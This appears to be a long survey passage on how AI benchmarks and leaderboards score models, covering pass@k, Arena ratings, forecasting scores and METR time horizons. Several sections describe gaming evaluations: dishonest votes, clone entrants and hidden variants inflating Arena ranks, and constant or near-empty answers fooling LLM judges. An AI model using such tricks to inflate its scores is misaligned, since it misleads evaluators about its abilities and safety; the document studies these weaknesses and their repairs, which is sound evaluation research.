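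Length limits also explain much of the effect of training on released models' scores. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the reasoning models they started from. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing an answer before the limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the original model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part, after subtracting problems that only the original model solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets.

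Even these apparent gains were mostly luck. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. Yang checked the gains on 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, mainly by giving the original model more attempts and reading the solutions. Only five of the gains held up.

An overall pass@k can hide gains and losses that offset each other. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model given standard training lost 6.3% of the problems it could previously solve and gained 5.4%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also finds that a model loses the ability to solve more problems during training than it gains. In the same paper, training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Standard training may therefore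 miss an improvement that a different choice of problems could bring.

Some of the dispute concerns what counts as being able to solve a problem. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested 13 versions of a one-billion-parameter model, saved during its reinforcement learning, on a set of school mathematics problems. Over the training, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge before this training. By the test that Yue and colleagues used, the rise at 256 attempts would suggest that the range of problems the model could solve had widened slightly.

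By late 2026, the evidence suggested that reinforcement learning can produce new methods in controlled settings, but that released models of up to 32 billion parameters gained mostly in reliability and in finishing on time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the original model already suited the task. The experiments used fairly small open models, so their results may not apply to the largest systems. More attempts at the same benchmarks won't by themselves settle whether training adds new abilities, because any answer with a nonzero probability eventually turns up. Researchers still have to decide how often a model must succeed at a task before that counts as an ability.

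### Repeated attempts to cause harm

The number of attempts in a safety test can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose System A has a 1% chance of complying with a harmful request on each attempt, while System B always complies with 5% of harmful requests and never with the others.

| Attempts at each request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 5% |
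| 100 | 63% | 5% |

A looks five times as safe with one attempt but is far worse with 100. The first row is relevant to harm done by people who ask once and accept a refusal. The last row better represents an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a useful answer, since the attacker then acts as the checker.

The pass@k of harmful responses is also 1 minus the pass^k of safe ones. A stays safe through all 100 attempts on 37% of requests, and B does on 95%. A developer who reports pass@k for capabilities because one success is enough should also report pass^k for safe behaviour when a single unsafe response is enough to cause harm.

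Cover@τ can be misleading here. At a threshold of 5%, A's coverage of harmful requests is 0 and B's is 5%, so A appears perfectly safe. Ignoring rare successes makes sense when they may be lucky guesses at a mathematics problem, but an attacker can use dangerous instructions even if the model rarely produces them.

A's failures are also harder to find. Testing 100 requests once each has a 37% chance of revealing none of A's failures, whereas one attempt at each request finds every request that B fails on. Evaluators also cannot work out the result of 100 attempts from the result of one, because it depends on how concentrated the failures are in particular requests.

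For that reason, evaluators worried about persistent attackers need to make many attempts at each request. They should also test at higher temperatures if attackers can change that setting. Even then, the formula assumes that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner than it predicts.

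## Win rates and ratings from pairwise comparisons

Pass@k relies on software to check each attempt, which isn't possible for essays, advice or most conversation. For these, benchmark organisers often show a judge (a person or another language model) two systems' answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The best-known example is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one.

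### From votes to scores

The simplest score is the win rate against a fixed baseline model, which is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to the baseline's. A tie usually counts as half a win. The benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use language models as judges, work this way. The average win rate is the mean of a model's win rates against all the other models in the ranking.

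Arena uses a Bradley–Terry rating. This gives each model $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

Arena finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, then rescales them so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. On that scale, a model with a 50-point lead should win 57% of the time. The ratings account for each opponent's strength, so not every pair of models has to be compared directly.

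Win rates and ratings reward answers that the chosen judges prefer to the opponents' answers on the chosen prompts. If the judges can't tell which of two answers is correct, they may choose the more polished one, and the score will then reward polish. Changing the judges, prompts or opponents can also change the ranking, even when the models stay the same.

### How an extra entrant can reverse a ranking

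Suppose B beats A in 55% of their comparisons, so B ranks first. Then a weaker model, C, joins. A beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 45% | 90% | 0.675 |
| B | 55% | – | 60% | 0.575 |
| C | 10% | 40% | – | 0.250 |

A now ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed and B still wins most of their direct comparisons.

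The order of the Bradley–Terry ratings reverses too. If every pair has the same number of votes, B leads A by 35 points without C and trails by 51 points with C. The ratings with C imply that A beats B 57% of the time, but A won 45% of the votes between them. This happens because the best-fitting scores make each model's expected number of wins equal to its actual number, so with equal votes for every pair, the model with more total wins has the higher rating.

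When some pairs get more votes than others, the ranking also depends on which pairs those are. In this example, A overtakes B once the A–C and B–C pairs each have more than a third as many votes as the A–B pair.

Voting theorists know this problem from the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. These 100 voters would produce exactly the win rates in the example:

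| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | B | A | C |
| 30 | A | C | B |
| 15 | A | B | C |
| 10 | C | B | A |

A gets 135 points, B gets 115 and C gets 50. B would beat either rival in a two-way election but finishes second here, mainly because 30 voters put B last. Dividing the points by 200 gives the average win rates.

Whether this is a misranking depends on what the ranking is used for. A is the right choice for someone who wants the model most likely to beat a random opponent from the list, but B is the better choice for someone deciding only between the two.

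If the Bradley–Terry formula described the voters exactly, the reversal could happen only by chance. The model with the higher score would do better against every opponent, so adding a new opponent couldn't help the lower-scoring model more. In the example, B's results against A and C imply under the formula that A should beat C about 55% of the time, far below the actual 90%. How much the problem matters in practice therefore depends on how far real votes depart from the formula.

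### Near-copies and Luce's axiom

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured one such departure in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Under the formula, A's results against B and B's against C determine how often A should beat C. This follows from Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available.

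Choice theorists have long expected the axiom to fail for very similar options. Such options share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so people compare them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more often than its overall appeal would suggest. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents imply only 60.3%.

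Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much more decisive such votes are by multiplying the rating gap between related models by a constant:

| Relation between the two models | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 |
| Sizes of the same generation | 1.26 |
| Other models from the same developer | 1.12 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. These figures exclude ties. If a tie counts as half a win, as on Arena, the multipliers fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller, newer set of votes showed the same pattern, but less precisely.

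Adjusting the ratings for this effect barely changes the leaderboard. The largest change was 8 points, and the rank correlation with the original order was 0.9999, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

The effect matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between two such models to within 3 percentage points. Indirect votes, which compare each model with other opponents, left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many were collected. About 400 direct votes would match that error, and more direct votes would reduce it further.

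### How far manipulation can move a model

The effects are much larger when somebody chooses the votes, entrants or prompts to favour one model. Earlier work had proved that Bradley–Terry ratings implicitly follow the Borda count, so in *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the ratings share that method's known weaknesses. They used about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models. In each simulation, they chose a model to promote, added votes or entrants, and recalculated the ratings.

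| What they changed | Largest rise |
|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | 20 places |
| Extra copies of other models | 15 places |
| Prompts in a language that suits the model | 15 places |
| Extra copies and favourable prompts together | 45 places |

A dishonest vote can help a model that isn't in the comparison by changing its rivals' ratings. If the promoted model does unusually well against an opponent, extra copies of that opponent have the same effect as C in the worked example. Favourable prompts help a model even when voters are honest, because the rating counts every vote equally, whatever the prompt's language or subject. When Fleisig and colleagues selected prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics instead of by language, the largest rise was 14 places. The easiest models to promote were often just below a cluster of others with similar ratings, where a few extra points moved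 them up several places.

These are the largest rises; on average, extra copies moved a model by 2.7 places. Fleisig and colleagues didn't try to change a live leaderboard, but they found that the manipulation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same rise there might take about fifty times as much manipulation.

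They also checked whether ordinary entrants already distort the ranking. Including or leaving out one family of models moved other models by up to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some of these changes, but not all.

An even smaller change can replace the first-ranked model. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing 3 of 57,477 votes could be enough. They chose those votes for their influence, and so small a change suffices only if the top two models are almost tied. Putting one model ahead of another by a statistically clear margin took about 13 times as many changes on average. The result therefore casts more doubt on the difference between first and second place than on the ranking as a whole.

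### Testing many variants and publishing one

A developer can also gain from luck by testing many variants of a model in private and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. The researchers, several of whom worked at the competing developer Cohere, also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

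After $n$ evenly matched votes, a rating has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. By luck alone, the best of 27 equally good variants will score about two standard errors too high on average, or 13 points. With 50 variants, the expected gain is about 14 points.

Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena disputed these figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that makes the same case, objects that the simulation combined luck with real differences in quality between variants. The simple estimate supports LMArena on the size of the gain from luck.

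But even 11 points can matter on a crowded leaderboard. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, March 2026) notes that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That is a gap of about 56 points, or an average of 3 points per place, so 11 points would be worth nearly four places.

The platform replied that new votes remove the bias, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 more votes came in. But if the rating still includes the 3,000 test votes, those new votes would shrink an 11-point gain from luck only to about 7 points. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the bias immediately, no matter how many variants the developer had tested.

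This wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a variant that Arena's voters really prefer. LMArena considers that a benefit, because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But it is a benefit only if the voters' preferences match what other users need. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the platform's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. Willison also objects that unpublished scores hide how well a developer's other attempts did. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every tested variant's score, which would answer that objection.

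Hidden variants also affect leaderboards that don't use votes. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand. That number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-identical variants tend to be lucky on the same questions. In the paper's examples, 27 variants had the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by accuracy, 391 of 394 leads over the next model were too small to be statistically clear even with no hidden variants. Ordinary sampling error is therefore the first concern when comparing most neighbouring models.

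### Copies that everyone can see

Even if private testing were banned, developers would have a similar incentive to enter several copies of a model openly. Hays and colleagues prove that doing so can improve a developer's chance of finishing first, even if voters follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Each copy gets its own votes, which gives the developer another chance of getting a high rating by luck.

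In their repair, You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer must also rank its own models. If the votes put two of them in the opposite order, both get the lower of the two scores. Suppose Cohere had entered its identical copies under this rule. If it had named the copy that scored 1,069 as the better one, its top score would have been 1,069. If it had named the other, both copies would have scored 1,052. Either way, Cohere's top score is the score of the copy it named, so entering a second copy gives it no extra chance of a high score.

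The rule relies on developers knowing which of their models is better, because an honest mistake can lower a good model's score to that of a weaker one. In simulations, the rule still made the overall ranking more accurate when developers made some mistakes.

### Automatic judges and the constant answer

A language model is a cheaper judge than a crowd of voters, but it may accept an answer that no person would. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* showed this in 2024 with a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt. The null model had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after the benchmark's correction for length, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto. Both results were top-ranked although the response never depended on the prompt, so the constant-strategy test would have exposed the fault.

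Judges have improved since, but not uniformly. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave judges nearly empty answers, some only a punctuation mark. GPT-4o accepted such answers as correct up to 35% of the time, while judges that the researchers had trained to reject them almost never accepted them.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared several defences and found that none was best on all three of security, accuracy on ordinary answers and cost. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that changing only the template for the judge's instructions could change its robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Benchmark maintainers should therefore repeat the constant-answer test whenever they change the judge or its instructions. Newer judges may well do better than those of 2025, but GPT-4o was vulnerable despite its high general ability.

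### What developers gain by improving

The mix of prompts also determines which improvements a rating rewards. Suppose A wins 450 of 1,000 votes against B. If voters then send 200 more prompts in a subject where A wins 80% of the time, A's total rises to 610 of 1,200, or 51%. A has overtaken B even though neither model changed and no one manipulated the votes.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model how developers would respond. Each of $N$ developers decides how much to invest in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. If developer $i$ has ability $\theta_{ik}$ in category $k$, its payoff is

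$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})-\text{cost}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the category's weight in the ranking, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in ability into a probability of winning.

A small improvement therefore raises a model's score more in a category with a high weight and against a rival of similar ability. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same improvement adds about three times as much to the chance of beating an equally rated model as to the chance of beating one rated 400 points higher or lower. A developer whose model already wins nearly every comparison in a category has little reason to improve it there, even if its answers are still often wrong.

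Raman and colleagues compared the model with Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers tended to improve most where they were behind. Each additional 10 points behind the leader was associated with about 5 points more improvement at the next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth shrank by 66%.

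Some developers still kept the same relative strengths throughout, such as Cohere in creative writing. The data can't show that the leaderboard caused any of these changes, since developers have other reasons to fix their weaknesses. But the narrowing gaps make small biases matter more, because more models are now within a few points of each other.

If organisers care about some subjects more than others, they can give each category a stated weight instead of accepting the mix of prompts that visitors send. This would also limit the effect of a flood of favourable prompts, at least if those prompts fall within one category.

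### Comparing the repairs

No single repair deals with all of these problems. For the choice between A and B, the main scores give different answers:

| Score | Higher-ranked model |
|---|---|
| Average win rate, with C in the ranking | A |
| Bradley–Terry, equal votes for each pair | A |
| Win rate against C | A |
| Direct comparison | B |

**Clone-robust weighting** gives a group of near-identical models the combined weight of one model. Suppose the third model is D instead of C, and A beats D 70% of the time while B beats D 65% of the time. With one D, B's average win rate is higher than A's, 0.600 to 0.575. With three copies of D, A leads 0.638 to 0.625. Weighting each copy by one-third restores the original order.

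Exact copies are easy to handle, but near-copies are harder. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) studies a related problem where developers use pairwise votes to train a model and the competitors are individual answers. It argues that robustness only to exact duplicates is a weak guarantee, because two answers may differ by just one synonym. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a weighted form of Bradley–Terry in which adding an answer changes the result arbitrarily little if it is similar enough to an existing one. To use this weighting, a leaderboard would need its own measure of similarity between models. Even then, the weighting wouldn't restore B's lead over A in the original example, because C isn't a copy of anything.

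Another way to limit the influence of weak entrants is to give less weight to the lower places in each voter's ranking. Nauru does this in its elections, giving 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. Under that rule, the 100 voters would still put A ahead of B, but only by 70.8 to 67.5. Fleisig and colleagues adapted the idea to Bradley–Terry ratings and found that it cut the largest rise caused by extra copies from 15 places to 8. The average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places, so the change helps with extreme cases more than typical ones.

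**Style control** changes what the rating measures. Arena's version adds the differences in length and formatting between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, which can then attribute part of the vote to them. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes longer answers and voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The plain rating would give that model a 70-point lead. If the effect of length were estimated correctly, style control would reduce the lead to zero. It can't remove the effect of a feature that isn't in the formula, such as flattery, and it may also take away credit for detail that users wanted.

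**A fixed set of opponents** stops new entrants from affecting other models' scores, but the choice of opponents then matters. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the single baseline for Arena-Hard and compared each resulting ranking with one based on all possible pairs. The rank correlation ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model in the set, and weak models also made poor baselines.

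Using o3 as the baseline makes the other models hard to rank because it beat all of them on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which they all lose doesn't help rank them. A baseline from the middle of the ranking works better, but 750 prompts are still too few to compare closely matched models. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results differ, Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting the difference would take about 1,000 to 1,400 prompts, depending on the baseline.

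**Direct comparisons** are the best guide for someone choosing between two models, because no other model can affect the result. The result still depends on the judges' tastes and the mix of prompts. Direct comparisons also need many votes: 300 models form 44,850 pairs, so 260 votes per pair would add up to nearly 12 million. The top 20 models form only 190 pairs, which would need about 49,000 votes.

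Arena-style leaderboards could therefore keep a rating for the full list and also publish direct results for the leading models. Sometimes the direct results will form a cycle, so any ranking has to place at least one model above another that beats it. Readers can see this only if the direct results are published.

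## Indices, skill scores and fitted curves built from other scores

Leaderboards often publish a figure calculated from item scores, such as a ratio to a baseline, a point on a fitted curve or an average over many tasks. Any of these calculations can change which response earns the best result, even if the score for each item is strictly proper.

### Dividing by a baseline

Rain is easy to forecast in a desert, so a low Brier penalty there doesn't prove much. The Brier skill score tries to allow for this by comparing a forecaster with a simple reference forecast:

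$$1-\frac{\text{forecaster's average Brier penalty}}{\text{reference's average Brier penalty}}.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who only matches the reference scores 0. The reference is often the base rate in the same sample. If it rained on 10% of the days, the reference is a 10% forecast every day.

Suppose a sample has ten days. The forecaster knows that one will be rainy and eight will be dry, and gives the remaining day a 50% chance of rain. If that day is dry, the base rate is 10% and the reference's average penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If it rains, the base rate is 20% and the penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The skill score divides the forecaster's penalty by the reference's, so the same error lowers the score more if the day is dry. Reporting 36% therefore gives the highest expected skill score, 0.800, compared with 0.783 for the honest 50%.

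The Brier skill score is not proper when its base rate is calculated from the same outcomes being forecast, because forecasters can raise their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe. This incentive shrinks as the sample grows, because one outcome barely changes the base rate of a large sample. For example, if 100 days are certain to be rainy, 899 are certain to be dry and one has a 50% chance of rain, the best report for the uncertain day is 49.8%.

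Fixing the reference in advance doesn't always help. Suppose the reference is always 10% and the ratio is calculated separately for each event. The reference's penalty is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who believes 30% does best by reporting 0.5%. Division is safe if the reference is always 50%, because its penalty is then 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

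Subtracting the reference's penalty is safer than dividing by it. The forecaster can't affect that penalty, so subtracting it changes the expected score of every possible report by the same amount. The forecasting site Metaculus does this with its peer score, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines as a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else.

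### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Each fortnightly round has 250 questions from prediction markets and 250 generated from data such as economic statistics. Systems that join at different times answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are hard to compare.

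Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe the solution, which is to adjust each score for the question's difficulty:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{Brier penalty}-\text{difficulty}+\text{average difficulty}.$$

For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market's price. The forecaster's report doesn't affect this, so the adjusted score is still proper. For a dataset question, a statistical model splits each Brier penalty into one part due to the forecaster and another due to the question. The forecaster's own penalties help determine the second part, so propriety is less obvious. But if the model uses ordinary least squares, the adjusted score is a weighted sum of Brier penalties. The weights depend on who answered which questions, not on the outcomes, and a larger penalty never improves the forecaster's own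 adjusted score. Honest reports therefore still have the best expected score.

In its last step, the leaderboard converts the average adjusted score, B, into a "Brier Index" of 100 × (1 − √B), which it has shown since March 2026. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* so that perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. They first called it strictly proper because it ranks systems in the same order as the Brier score, but withdrew the claim after two readers objected. On a single question, the square root turns the squared error into the absolute error, which rewards forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have.

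The table gives the best report when every question has a 70% chance of "yes", the outcomes are independent and the forecaster gives the same report throughout.

| Number of questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 500 | 70.04% |

ForecastBench scores most systems on hundreds of questions, so the distortion is negligible. It would be larger if many outcomes depended on the same event, because those questions would be more like a single question.

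The adjustment also makes the index incomparable across dates. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, shows this with the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024. Their adjusted penalty on market questions has stayed 0.0173 below the market's, but their published index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because newer questions had raised the average difficulty that the formula adds back.

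Subtraction also assumes that a harder question raises everyone's penalty by the same amount. Dominus found that when the market's squared error rises by 1 unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.67. A forecaster who gets hard questions therefore looks better than an equally good one who gets easy questions. This changes the superforecasters' adjusted score by about 0.0006, which is too small to matter. In the institute's own simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score.

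A bigger concern is what a good market score means. ForecastBench's tournament includes the market price in its prompts, and in 2025 GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. According to Dominus, simply submitting the price would have scored 70.9 in August 2026, and three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher. In a stricter test on 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, after a correction for the number of tests. (That test used a price ten days newer than the one in the prompt, so it was a little unfair to the entrants.)

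None of this overturns the main result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But on market questions, parity means being about as good as people who had also seen the market price. Reporting the score a system would get by copying that price would make this clear, as reporting the best constant strategy's score does for other metrics.

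### METR's 50% time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives tasks to both AI systems and human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it condenses the results into a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a fitted curve predicts that the system will succeed half the time. If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ the horizon, the predicted chance of success is

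$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Each system has its own fitted $h$ and $\beta$. The log-odds of success are linear in the logarithm of task length, and the horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero.

Suppose a system succeeds on 60% of 1-minute tasks and 55% of 64-minute tasks. Its log-odds of success fall from 0.405 to 0.201 as tasks get 64 times as long. At that rate, they reach zero, which means 50% success, when tasks get another 59 times as long, so the horizon is about 3,800 minutes, or 63 hours.

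If the system then improves to 95% on the 1-minute tasks and doesn't change on the longer ones, the line starts at 2.944 and still passes through 0.201 at 64 minutes. It is now much steeper and reaches zero at about 87 minutes. The horizon has fallen by 98% even though the system improved, so the metric isn't monotone.

With two task lengths, an improvement can lower the horizon only when the horizon is longer than both or shorter than both. With many tasks, one can work out from the equations of the fit that an extra success on a task of length $t$ lowers the horizon when

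$$(\log h-m)\,(m-\log t)>v.$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of log task length, with more weight on tasks whose predicted chance of success is closer to 50%. For a strong system, this means a horizon well above the typical informative task and an extra success on a task well below it. For a weak system, the horizon is well below the typical informative task and the extra success is on a task well above it. If the test has many tasks on both sides of the horizon, $m$ is close to $\log h$ and the problem mostly disappears.

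METR found the effect in its own data when it replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success, nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Opus 4.6 was the strongest of the 20 models in the analysis and the only one whose 50% horizon fell substantially. The test had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

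The short tasks have so much influence because the fit maximises a logarithmic score. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success, a failure lowers the score ten times as much as it would if the curve had predicted 50%. A few careless failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

Other parts of the method matter too:

- **Weights.** The 228 tasks come in about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as one on its own. Dropping these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.
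- **Regularisation.** Until March 2026, the fit included a penalty on large values of $\beta$, which made every curve too shallow. METR called this a mistake, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.
- **Task mix.** Most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because of a few research tasks on which it did very well.

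METR replies that reasonable alternative curves mostly give lower 50% horizons for recent models, but that these still fall within its wide confidence intervals. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty. A METR employee, speaking personally in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, also pointed out that many other curves give the same exponential trend. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), also found the trend more robust than the horizons themselves. When it allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

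That is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't help someone comparing two strong models. One of METR's alternatives, which gives every system the same slope, would help. An extra success can then only raise the horizon, provided the slope doesn't change. In the two-point example, using the steeper slope for both versions makes the horizon rise from about 16 minutes to 87. The shared-slope method also predicted results on unseen task families better than any other METR tried. METR's method page still describes a separate curve for each system.

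Another objection is that equal ratios of human time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) allowed the relation between the two to be curved rather than assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

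Adding longer tasks is the most direct way to fix the monotonicity failure. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This should help until models reach the end of the new range.

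### What an average hides

An average is monotone as long as each item's score is, but monotonicity only covers changes that make nothing worse. Suppose a benchmark has 90 routine questions and 10 that test whether a model withholds dangerous instructions. A developer updates the model:

| | Routine questions passed | Safety questions passed | Average over 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 63 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 73% |
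| New version | 72 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 76% |

The average score rises by 3 points even though the new version of the model fails six safety questions that the old version passed. The new version ranks higher as long as each safety question counts for less than 1.5 routine ones. Giving the two groups of questions equal weight would reverse the order, with 85% for the old version and 60% for the new one, but enough routine successes could still make up for a safety failure. If no number of routine successes should do so, the benchmark needs a separate minimum score for safety.

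Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask which weights a benchmark should use when developers respond to them. They adapt a standard economic model of an employer who pays a worker for several measured tasks. The benchmark designer publishes a weight for each item, and the developer then chooses how much effort to put into each kind of improvement. The designer wants to maximise social value minus the costs of that effort and of the risk the developer bears.

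In the simplest case, where each item needs its own kind of effort and its noise is independent of the others', the best weight is

$$v=w\cdot\frac{x}{x+rs}.$$

Here $w$ is the item's value to society, $x$ is how far a given incentive improves it, $s$ is the variance of its score and $r$ is the developer's aversion to risk. The developer's best response improves the item by $xv$.

For example, suppose a safety item has four times the social value of a routine item but is only a quarter as easy to improve.

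| | Routine item | Safety item |
|---|---|---|
| Social value, $w$ | 1 | 4 |
| Improvability, $x$ | 4 | 1 |
| Improvement with equal weights of 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Best weights without noise | 1 | 4 |
| Resulting improvement | 4 | 4 |
| Best weights with noise ($rs=1$) | 0.8 | 2 |
| Resulting improvement | 3.2 | 2 |

Equal weights direct most of the improvement to the routine item because it is easier to improve. When the safety item's score is noisy, the best weight on it in the model is half its social value, because a noisy reward is a poor incentive for a risk-averse developer. Using that weight could be dangerous if people also use the index to decide whether a system is safe to release. A rare, erratic failure may deserve more attention in that decision, even if it makes a poor training target. Testing the item more often to reduce the noise would be better than lowering its weight.

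The full model also allows one kind of effort to affect several items. Suppose a unit of training raises the routine score by 3 points and lowers the safety score by 1. With equal weights, the total rises by 2, so the developer gains by doing it. If a safety point is worth five routine points, the same training does net harm.

Haupt and colleagues then estimated the three ingredients for a collection of multiple-choice benchmarks called OLMES, which includes MMLU:

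- For social value, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with, and had a language model match test questions to kinds of work. Only 6% of the matches, by weight, were to activities where workers welcomed both. In a sample of 317 questions, every one of the 52 mathematics questions was worth less on both counts than some general-knowledge question.
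- For improvability, they compared versions of a four-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of training. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest way to improve 50% of questions, reinforcement learning 35% and more pretraining 14%. Questions in the last group typically cost 29 times as much to improve as those in the first.
- For variance, they compared eight training runs of a much smaller model that differed only in their random starting points. Questions from HellaSwag, whose wrong answers were chosen to fool models, had about three times the noise of MMLU questions after an adjustment for difficulty.

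This is good evidence that equally weighted questions offer very unequal returns on effort. The experiment doesn't test whether different weights would change what developers do, and Haupt and colleagues don't calculate a final set of weights. They acknowledge that their measure of social value leaves out safety. Someone building a safety index would have to replace the workers' survey with estimates of harm, which could completely change the ranking of questions.

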